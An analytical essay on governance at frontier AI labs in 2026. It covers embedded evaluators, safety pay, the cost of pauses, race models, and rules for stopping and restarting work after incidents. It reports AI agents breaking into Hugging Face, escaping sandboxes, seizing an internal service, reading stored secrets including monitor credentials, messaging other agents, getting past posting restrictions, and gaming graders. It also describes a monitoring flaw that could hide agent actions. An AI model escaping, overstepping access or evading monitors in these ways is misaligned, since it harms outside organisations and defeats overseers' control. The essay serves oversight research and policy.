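*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by the end of November Amodei was describing METR, SecureBio and Accenture together as having "employee-like access". Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, only METR had such access.

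### Has OpenAI kept its matching pledge?

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

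The exercise shows how much even two outsiders can find with access to a company's code and staff, but its publication terms were poor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI redacted.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November are better on that point but fall well short of Altman's promise. The table compares the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, with those for the two evaluators at Anthropic.

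| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
| Publication | No approval needed | Needs approval | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Disputed redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Anthropic can refuse the whole report | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

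According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can't remove one of Apollo's findings merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the supporting evidence. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule prevents rumours from appearing as findings, but it gives OpenAI a say over information that only employees are likely to provide.

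The other three agreements are narrower. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

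None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee, by contrast, can write to any colleague, follow a problem into another team, and still be working there in six months. By late November, OpenAI had not kept its pledge of "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense of the phrase. It had started several worthwhile investigations, which it presented as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary September agreement that provides for outside assessments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

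The limits on conversation may do more harm than the limits on documents, because outsiders rarely know which of a million transcripts to open, and someone like the tester does. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others. If the tester weren't on the list and wrote to Apollo about her 20 incidents, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her.

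## Pay, budgets and competition: making a delay affordable

Even if the tester gets to show the board her 20 incidents, she and nearly everyone who hears about them probably own shares in the company. If the launch is delayed, they all become poorer, at least for a while. The company also owes money for chips it has reserved, and a competitor may release its own model during the month's delay she is asking for.

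### Paying for what the company can count

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will probably teach more of what the test covers and less of what it doesn't, such as curiosity.

In the simplest version the job has two tasks, the firm can measure only the first, and the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay. The best bonus for each unit of work on the first task is then

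B₁ − s × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are what a unit of work on each task is worth to the firm, and s is how much work the second task loses when the first gains a unit. Suppose the first task is shipping features, the second is checking them, and each extra hour of shipping takes half an hour from checking. If both are worth 1 an hour, the bonus should be 0.5. If checking is worth 2, the bonus should be zero, even though the firm can count features perfectly. This assumes that people do some checking without a reward for it, which seems fair for people who chose to work on safety.

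The American bank Wells Fargo gave branch staff targets for the number of accounts they sold, and over several years they opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorised. An AI company can count launches and users just as easily, but it has nothing to count when a tester catches a fault early.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dealing with this problem by putting the measurable tasks in some jobs and the rest in others. The product team could then keep its launch bonuses, while the testers got a flat salary. But AI companies usually give shares to all their employees, including the testers, and shares strongly reward commercial success.

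### The tester's four million dollars

Suppose a safety tester owns $4 million of company shares and expects a month's delay to cut their value by 5%. If she recommends the delay and the company agrees, she expects to lose $200,000. A $20,000 safety bonus would cover a tenth of that. A bonus large enough to cover all of it would pay her $200,000 for recommending a delay, which would give her an incentive to conclude that one is necessary.

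Her shares also give her some reason to be careful. The table shows how likely a serious accident has to be before the delay is in her own financial interest, assuming the accident would cut the shares' value by 40% and the delay would prevent it.

| Her shares | Loss from the delay | Loss from an accident | Delay pays her if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can sell half after the launch, before any accident | $200,000 | $800,000 | 25% |
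| She has to keep them all | $200,000 | $1,600,000 | 12.5% |
| She has to keep them all for four years, and the price recovers to 1% below where it was | $40,000 | $1,600,000 | 2.5% |

A longer vesting period, the time before employees fully own their shares, therefore helps because she can't sell before the accident and has less reason to care about a temporary fall. But it does little if the 5% fall is permanent because the company has lost its lead. The share price also leaves out most of the harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, the company should have held back any model with more than a 6.25% chance of being unsafe, but in the second row she would tolerate a 12.5% chance.

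Clawback, the power to take back pay after awarding it, can deter people from hiding safety problems. Suppose the head of product owns the same shares and could save his $200,000 by hiding the 20 incidents. If the company can reclaim all $4 million, he should expect to lose money by hiding them once the chance of discovery is above 5%. However, clawback works only against conduct that somebody can prove, so it also gives people a reason not to write things down. OpenAI's old exit agreements also showed that a company can threaten people's shares to keep critics quiet. Independent directors should therefore hold the power, and it should cover a short list of acts, such as concealing a test result or bypassing a gate. The list should exclude talking to an evaluator.

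### Safety pay in oil, software and banking

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for its executives' annual bonuses. In 2011 the company told shareholders that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety performance, and it paid the executives accordingly. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses, more than $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

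The formula used the rate of recordable incidents and a score for how severe incidents could have been. Most recordable incidents on a rig are things like falls and crushed fingers, which a company can reduce without making a blowout less likely. An AI company that rewarded a low count of unauthorised actions would have the same problem, because most of those are trivial. The head of product would also have a personal reason to ask the tester to reclassify the five borderline cases.

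Microsoft relied more on judgement. In April 2024 a US government review board found that a Chinese break-in to its email systems the year before had been preventable. From that July, Microsoft made cybersecurity a third of the individual performance element in its senior leaders' bonuses. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller bonus for the year just ended, and Microsoft's board cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. The cut equalled about 7% of his total pay, which was still $79.1 million, mostly in shares. Microsoft was reorganising its security work at the same time, so nobody can say how much the pay rule improved security.

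Banks have gone furthest in deferring bonuses and clawing them back. Since 2015, British rules have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. From 2016, the most senior bankers also had to wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, although regulators cut this to four years in 2025. In the United States, Wells Fargo cancelled or took back about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay, but only after the scandal over fake customer accounts became public.

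The research gives limited support for deferring pay. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, show in a model that moderate deferral can make a manager take more care over risk, depending on his other job prospects and how quickly the risks come to light. Very long deferral backfires because motivating him becomes too expensive for the bank. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives held larger stakes did no better in the 2008 crisis and perhaps did worse. These executives had mostly kept their shares and lost large sums. This is a problem for the second row of the table, because it suggests that the prospect of losing money does little to restrain people who don't expect an accident.

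### Pay at Anthropic

No public evidence links executives' pay to AI safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though most of their bonus rules are private. The best public evidence is Anthropic's prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the company's rules on executive pay in some detail, and the safeguards it lists are financial. Executives may trade only in set periods. They may not hedge their shares, which at least stops them from insuring themselves against a fall in the share price after an accident. Anthropic can claw back pay after a financial restatement, but US stock exchanges have required this of listed companies since 2023. Under this policy, an executive could lose money over a false revenue figure but not over a false statement in a risk report. A small change to the policy's text would extend it to risk reports.

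No safety bonus would have much effect on the founders. Dario Amodei received about $18 million in 2025, most of it in shares and options. Financial Express lists his holding at 245 million shares, including some options. At $74 each, the middle of the price range before the listing, they would be worth about $18 billion, so a 5% fall would cost him about $900 million. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that he and the other founders were each about to sell some $250 million of shares. All seven have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. A loss on paper would hardly change how they live, though it may matter more to an engineer who is counting on her shares to buy a house.

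The directors' pay is easier to deal with. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside directors get $100,000 a year in cash, plus committee fees, and $325,000 in shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $16,000 on a year's grant. That is unlikely to sway anyone so senior, but paying them entirely in cash would remove any doubt.

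In October 2026 Anthropic's three top executives signed severance agreements. An executive dismissed without cause gets at least a year's salary and another 12 months of vesting. The people who might need such protection after blocking a launch are less senior. Offering it to the lead testers would cost very little.

### Ninety days without a launch

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposed that boards "fund the pause". Before approving a launch, they would ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills continue, what the company still owes customers, and what happens to cash and pay.

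Public figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion, up about 45% in three months, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If a delayed release stopped that growth for a quarter while customers kept paying for the existing models, Anthropic would forgo about $7.7 billion in revenue. Two customers bring in roughly a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, and if both also left, it would lose another $3.4 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the two losses together would use about 8% of that money.

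A long pause would be harder to afford. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion that year, slightly less than the computing bill alone. About half the total is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $110 billion a year after the first year. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing agreements, so it has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing. Each new contract of this kind makes a pause of several years harder to choose.

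The cost of a pause depends heavily on its type. If Anthropic stops training, it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It seems to need the capacity, because it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which pushed it from a profit the quarter before to a loss. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training but earns nothing from it yet. A company could plan for either case when it signs its contracts, by paying a little more for the right to defer deliveries, resell capacity or switch chips from training to serving. SpaceXAI has little reason to offer Anthropic such terms after signing, since it will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

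### What the staff do meanwhile

A company with enough cash to pause can still lose its researchers. People who train models have little to do during a pause, while a rival that is still training can offer them work and shares that may rise in value. Each departure makes the company look weaker, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares and gives the next person a reason to leave. Managers who expect this will avoid starting a pause. In November 2023, with a share sale at stake, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together within days of Sam Altman's firing.

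In its original scaling policy, Anthropic sensibly promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, to use the pause to work on security and other safeguards, and to keep customers on models that had already passed their tests. The second commitment takes the most preparation. A researcher who has spent years making training runs faster can't start useful security work right away unless somebody has already listed the tasks, found her a manager and given her access to the right systems.

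Anthropic tried something like this in late 2026, when it moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security during its pretraining delay. So the work existed, and the company could find people to do it. But the test was easy because the group was small and had reasons to stay. Anthropic's revenue per employee implies a workforce of at least 5,000, so 100 people is about 2% of it, though a larger share of the technical staff. Those who moved knew the delay would probably end in January, and the company was about to list its shares. It isn't clear how many of them would otherwise have been idle. A better test would be whether reassignment still worked in the fourth month of a pause with no end date.

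Holmström and Milgrom's argument also applies to the transfers. If researchers' old managers still decide their promotions, the researchers will want to return to work those managers can measure. Before the move, the company should decide who will judge the researchers' work during it and by what criteria.

Customers noticed very little of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after its prospectus disclosed the delay. Postponing pretraining by six weeks affects sales only from the time the resulting model would have been ready, some time in 2027, so whatever the delay costs Anthropic is still to come.

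### Why more rivals make it harder to wait

The fear of losing ground to competitors is probably the strongest argument against any delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across most intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which slows its work but lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

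A simpler contest with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of everyone's combined speed, and the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is proportional to the winner's own speed. Winning safely is worth 100. A disaster costs every firm 100, whoever caused it. If N firms each choose the speed that is best for themselves, the chance of disaster is

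(N − 1) / (3N − 1).

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

When more than three firms race, each expects a net loss but still takes part. With five firms, each expects −14 from racing and −27 from dropping out, because a firm that drops out can no longer win and the disaster would still hit it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms in their own model. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that firms race because the others are racing, and "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

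Whether one firm should slow down alone depends on how many rivals it has. If one of two firms visibly halves its speed, the other slows by about a fifth. The chance of disaster drops from 20% to 13%, and the careful firm ends up slightly better off, at 22. If one of three firms does the same, the other two slow by only a tenth, and the chance of disaster drops from 25% to 20%. The careful firm ends up slightly worse off, at −1.3, while each of its rivals gains 10. If all three halved their speed together, the chance of disaster would be 12.5% and each would gain about 17.

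All this assumes that rivals can see the slowdown and believe it. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account, competitors should slow down in response to a convincing commitment. No outsider could check the dates of Anthropic's delay, so a sceptical rival had little to respond to. That is a commercial reason to let an embedded evaluator confirm the dates.

Four policies help in some versions of the model: commitment, consolidation into fewer firms, a cautious public project that would make private firms more careful, and regulation of resources such as chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. In that case, limiting chips could increase the danger.

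These results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, models a race in which everyone is destroyed if activity passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make everybody less reckless. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. In the invented contest, it does deter them, and doubling it cuts the risk with three firms from 25% to 18%.

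*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to quantifying the industry. In its model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. A common rule on research spending would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario, and Gan fitted the model to them, so neither is a forecast. The comparison between policies is more useful. Making every laboratory devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, because the laboratories still race. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also expects the White House Accord not to slow anyone, since it sets no limit on speed.

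### Investors and competition law

The prospectus disclosed the delay before investors could buy shares. It also included a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. Such a warning helps a company that wants to be able to wait, because shareholders who later sue over a missed date will have trouble claiming they weren't told. Anthropic has further legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation and must also consider the people its conduct affects, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on the first page.

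Investors bought the shares anyway. On 30 November, when Amodei's essay put the six-week delay in the headlines, the price rose by about 7%. Tech Trenches concluded that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but admitted that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which could account for some of the rise. The rise is also weak evidence because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so the price presumably reflected it from the first day of trading. The essay's new material included a proposed law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, which investors might well have liked. The episode does show that a delay of this size needn't prevent a very large share sale, but it provides little evidence about a delay that loses a company its lead.

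The prospectus is also less bold than the essays. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic won't pace its progress unless the whole industry does. By his account, the prospectus also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business and says Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Investors who believed this would have good reason to object to a longer pause. OpenAI responded mostly with statements. On the same day as Amodei's essay, it called for limits on superintelligence and asked every frontier developer to commit to keeping people in control, but Tech Trenches found no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement in its post.

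The obvious solution, an agreement among the companies to slow down together, may be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and jointly postponing products closely resembles this. A safety motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. European law also restricts agreements that limit technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Even proposing an agreement can be risky. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies merely for inviting a rival to collude,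 as it did with the truck rental firm U-Haul in 2010.

A court might be more likely to accept an agreement on a narrow safety standard than one on a general slowdown, but no AI company has tested this, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against being the first. Companies have safer options. Each may delay its own models for its own reasons and say so publicly. They may also lobby together for a law, because US courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the result would limit competition. If a law made every frontier developer wait 60 days, they wouldn't need an agreement with each other, and a company that obeyed it wouldn't have to justify to its engineers why it was waiting while a rival kept training.

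## Deciding when an incident forces the timing

Gates, triggers and cash reserves help a company that can choose when to decide, but after a serious incident it no longer has that choice. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had to argue for caution that day, because teams from across the company joined the response and executives received regular reports. But OpenAI didn't publish a full account until 26 August. In late October it was still reviewing its agents' past activity and had by then informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

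An incident brings immediate support for a hard safety decision, but the evidence takes weeks or months to gather. By then the support has probably faded, as researchers want their machines back and reporters move on. A company can therefore make two separate decisions. Within minutes or hours, it decides whether to stop work, and it keeps the stop easy to reverse. It decides whether to resume only once it has evidence, but while everyone still remembers why the work stopped, it writes down what evidence it will need.

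### Why the first stop should be short

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm during a test of an AI agent, and there is a 5% chance that the agent has escaped. If it has, letting it run causes a loss of 100. Each day of stopping causes a loss of 1. The expected loss from letting the agent run is 5, compared with 1 for a one-day stop and 14 for a two-week stop, so an engineer who expects any stop to last two weeks is right to let the test run.

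Now suppose she stops it for a day and investigates. The investigation clears nine out of ten false alarms, and also wrongly clears one real escape in ten. About 14% of alarms remain uncleared, and 32% of those are real. Keeping the test stopped for another 13 days is then clearly worthwhile, since it costs 13 and avoids an expected loss of 32. The whole procedure has an expected cost of about 3.3:

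1 + 0.14 × 13 + 0.005 × 100 = 3.32.

That is less than the loss from ignoring every alarm, and much less than the loss from stopping for two weeks each time. The reduction depends on stops being short unless somebody finds a reason to extend them, and on people accepting that 19 out of 20 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. The company is also building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, which is a large overhead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the monitoring would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI tuned the monitor after studying that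 incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

The table lists OpenAI's main stops and withheld releases of the year.

| Decision | Trigger | Scope | Condition for resuming | Time from event to decision |
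|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal model withdrawn, later restored (disclosed 20 July) | It got round restrictions while staff were using it | Internal access to that model | New tests and monitoring, and a replay of past failures | Not given |
| Evaluation blocked and research models shut down, 20–25 July | A security alert on 19 July, then the link to Hugging Face | One evaluation, then all training and use of the model most involved | Separate review of each kind of work | 1 to 6 days after the alert; 9 to 14 days after the break-in began |
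| Two-week training pause; largest run held until 28 August | The break-in and early findings about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | New safety and security requirements | Start date not given; announced 29 days after OpenAI made the link |
| Astra slowed on 7 August; restricted release announced 1 September | Tests of Astra's cyber capability | Parts of its development, and its advanced cyber functions | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | Same day as the preliminary finding |
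| Frontier training paused, 20 September to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | AI agents attack the defences, and staff repair what they find | Same day, counting back from the restart |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (reported 28 September) | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Not reported | Not reported |

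OpenAI's accounts mostly use "we" for whoever made the decisions. Under its framework, executives make decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the repairs after the break-in went through the company's usual safety governance. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return. Presumably, this wasn't clear to staff in July.

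The first case in the table went well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

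OpenAI itself decided which failures were minor, and a model doesn't always attempt the same thing when replayed. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already used the method in their own work, which the stop couldn't undo. Still, the company limited access first, stopped when it saw something new, and tested the repair against the original fault. It published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face.

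### The chances to stop before the break-in

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.

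Late on 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and it failed. The next day investigators found that the agents had taken control of the service, so they switched it off, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' passwords and closed the route the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent had reached the internet by a different route, three days before the break-in began.

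The on-call staff in June may have acted reasonably, because the evaluation asked agents to attack computer systems and staff would have expected signs of an attack. But they seem to have asked whether a stop was necessary. If stopping for a day had been routine, they could have asked instead whether anyone could explain everything the agents were doing, and probably nobody could on 27 June.

The restart on 7 July looks like the worse mistake. OpenAI had closed one security hole but hadn't dealt with the agents' habit of looking for holes, and the leaders handling the incident didn't know what the other team had seen in May. Attacking the rebuilt service for a day, with no internet connection behind it, might well have revealed the second route, because the agents found it in about that time.

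OpenAI also had trouble shutting everything down. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research models involved, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The agents had also been able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company therefore needs a current list of where each model runs, and a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on systems the model may have reached.

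### Restarting in August and October

OpenAI restarted its work in stages. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, trained on a smaller scale, and restarted the largest run on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the break-in. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This order is sensible if the large run had met the new requirements and the smaller ones hadn't. Restarting in stages also avoids having to choose between keeping everything stopped and restarting everything at once.

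The public figures cover only a small part of what the August pause cost. Experts put the computing used to investigate the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate excludes the value of the delayed research, which was probably far greater.

OpenAI also used the incident to test Astra before releasing it. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This result was a better reason to release Astra than the passage of time. But the test resembled an incident the company had just spent weeks studying, and a new fault might look different. A few weeks later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*,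 reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. If the report is right, one model's good behaviour was weak evidence of how the next would behave.

The September pause began much faster. Press Trust of India dated the event to 20 September, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI therefore paused on the day of the event. The responders didn't wait to see whether the model would do any damage, presumably because they had learned from the July break-in.

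The restart was also based on better evidence than the one on 7 July. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new defences. The models escaped from isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. It reported no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That standard allows routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

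The standard may be reasonable, because no defence is perfect, but outsiders learned of it three weeks after training had resumed. When the pause began, Associated Press reported only that OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which almost any repair could satisfy. With a condition written on 20 September, such as "agents attack the environment for five days and reach the internet without detection in none of the attempts", everybody would have known what to expect, and a hasty restart would have been easier to spot.

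Outside checking came later still. METR's agreement to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run dates from November, after frontier training had restarted.

### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during evaluations in an outside partner's environment, which had an internet connection by mistake. The earliest happened in April, according to Anadolu Agency, more than three months before the response. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of such records, so it had not noticed the incidents and nobody had decided to carry on despite them.

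Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what it halted and on what terms it resumed.

| Halted | Resumed when | State on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Partners had accepted rules on isolation, scope and live monitoring | Running |
| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | A new detector could block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person; riskier tests had moved to stronger isolation | Running, after a brief halt |
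| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | A similar detector was in place | Mostly running after several weeks; some waiting for manual review or a better detector |

Anthropic published clearer conditions than OpenAI did, at least for evaluations, but it halted less. An essay on LessWrong, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, judged Anthropic's training pause to be smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. It also argued that a person has to investigate when a detector blocks an escape attempt, because every attempt shows that something is wrong with the model and blocking it removes only the symptom.

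Anthropic resumed most of this work before it understood why its models had behaved as they did. Its assessment was still continuing at the end of August, and it later wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Resuming because isolation had improved is defensible, since isolation works whatever the model's goals are, but it becomes less defensible as models get better at escaping.

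Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year without any public incident. In February its staff noticed that a model in training was learning to please its graders in odd ways, such as writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. They discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier copy of the model. In April they froze changes to the training environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than anyone could check them. They found faults in more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a fresh review. Even then, some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms.

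### The record of stop-work authority

Many industries give ordinary workers stop-work authority, the right to halt dangerous work without asking a manager. Its record is mixed, although it looks like the obvious remedy for what happened on 27 June.

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon rig had this authority. On the evening of the explosion, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. They released the pressure in the drill pipe, but it climbed back to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. A second test on another pipe looked fine. Somebody suggested a harmless explanation for the first result, and the supervisors accepted it. The crew then replaced the heavy fluid that was holding back the oil and gas, and the well blew out within a few hours.

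*Deep Water* (2011), the national commission's report, rejected the harmless explanation. It also found no standard procedure for interpreting the test, either in regulations or in written industry guidance. The well was weeks behind schedule, and in a survey a month earlier, 46% of the crew had said that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fear and lateness can't have helped, but the more basic reason nobody stopped the work is that the people in charge had convinced themselves the test had passed, so having the right to stop made no difference.

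Airlines have tried to solve this with exact criteria. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height, the pilots should abandon the landing and go round again. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Nearly all the rest landed safely, so crews came to see the rule as too strict. One remedy in the report was to give pilots criteria they would find more realistic.

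Toyota's factories are the usual success story. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that section. Workers pull the cord often, most pulls barely disrupt production, and nobody treats a pull as an accusation. This evidence comes from one company, and its habits may owe as much to the culture around the cord as to the cord itself.

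The three cases suggest that people use a stop when it is short and ordinary and they believe in the criterion for using it. On-call staff at an AI company could, for example, stop the work if nobody can explain within 30 minutes what an agent is doing outside its task. If they decide to carry on, someone else should review that decision the next day. In June, such a review might have brought the alert to the team that had seen the messages in May.

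### A rule for stopping and restarting

The tester's company could fit its rule on one page:

- Anyone who runs or monitors a model may stop a test, a training run or internal use for 24 hours without asking.
- A duty manager from another team reviews the stop before the 24 hours are up. She can end it, or extend it to a fixed date.
- If she extends it, she writes down that day what evidence will allow a restart.
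- Someone who neither runs the project nor made the repair approves the restart.
- Nobody loses pay, promotion or interesting work over a stop made in good faith.

The company has to decide what happens to a stop that nobody reviews. If the stop lapses, the project team can get past it by waiting. If it continues, one employee's mistake can halt a project while the manager who should review it is on holiday. It is probably best to let ordinary stops lapse but keep the work stopped when a model may have left its isolated environment. The company also needs to prevent people from renewing the same stop repeatedly, for instance by requiring new evidence for a second one.

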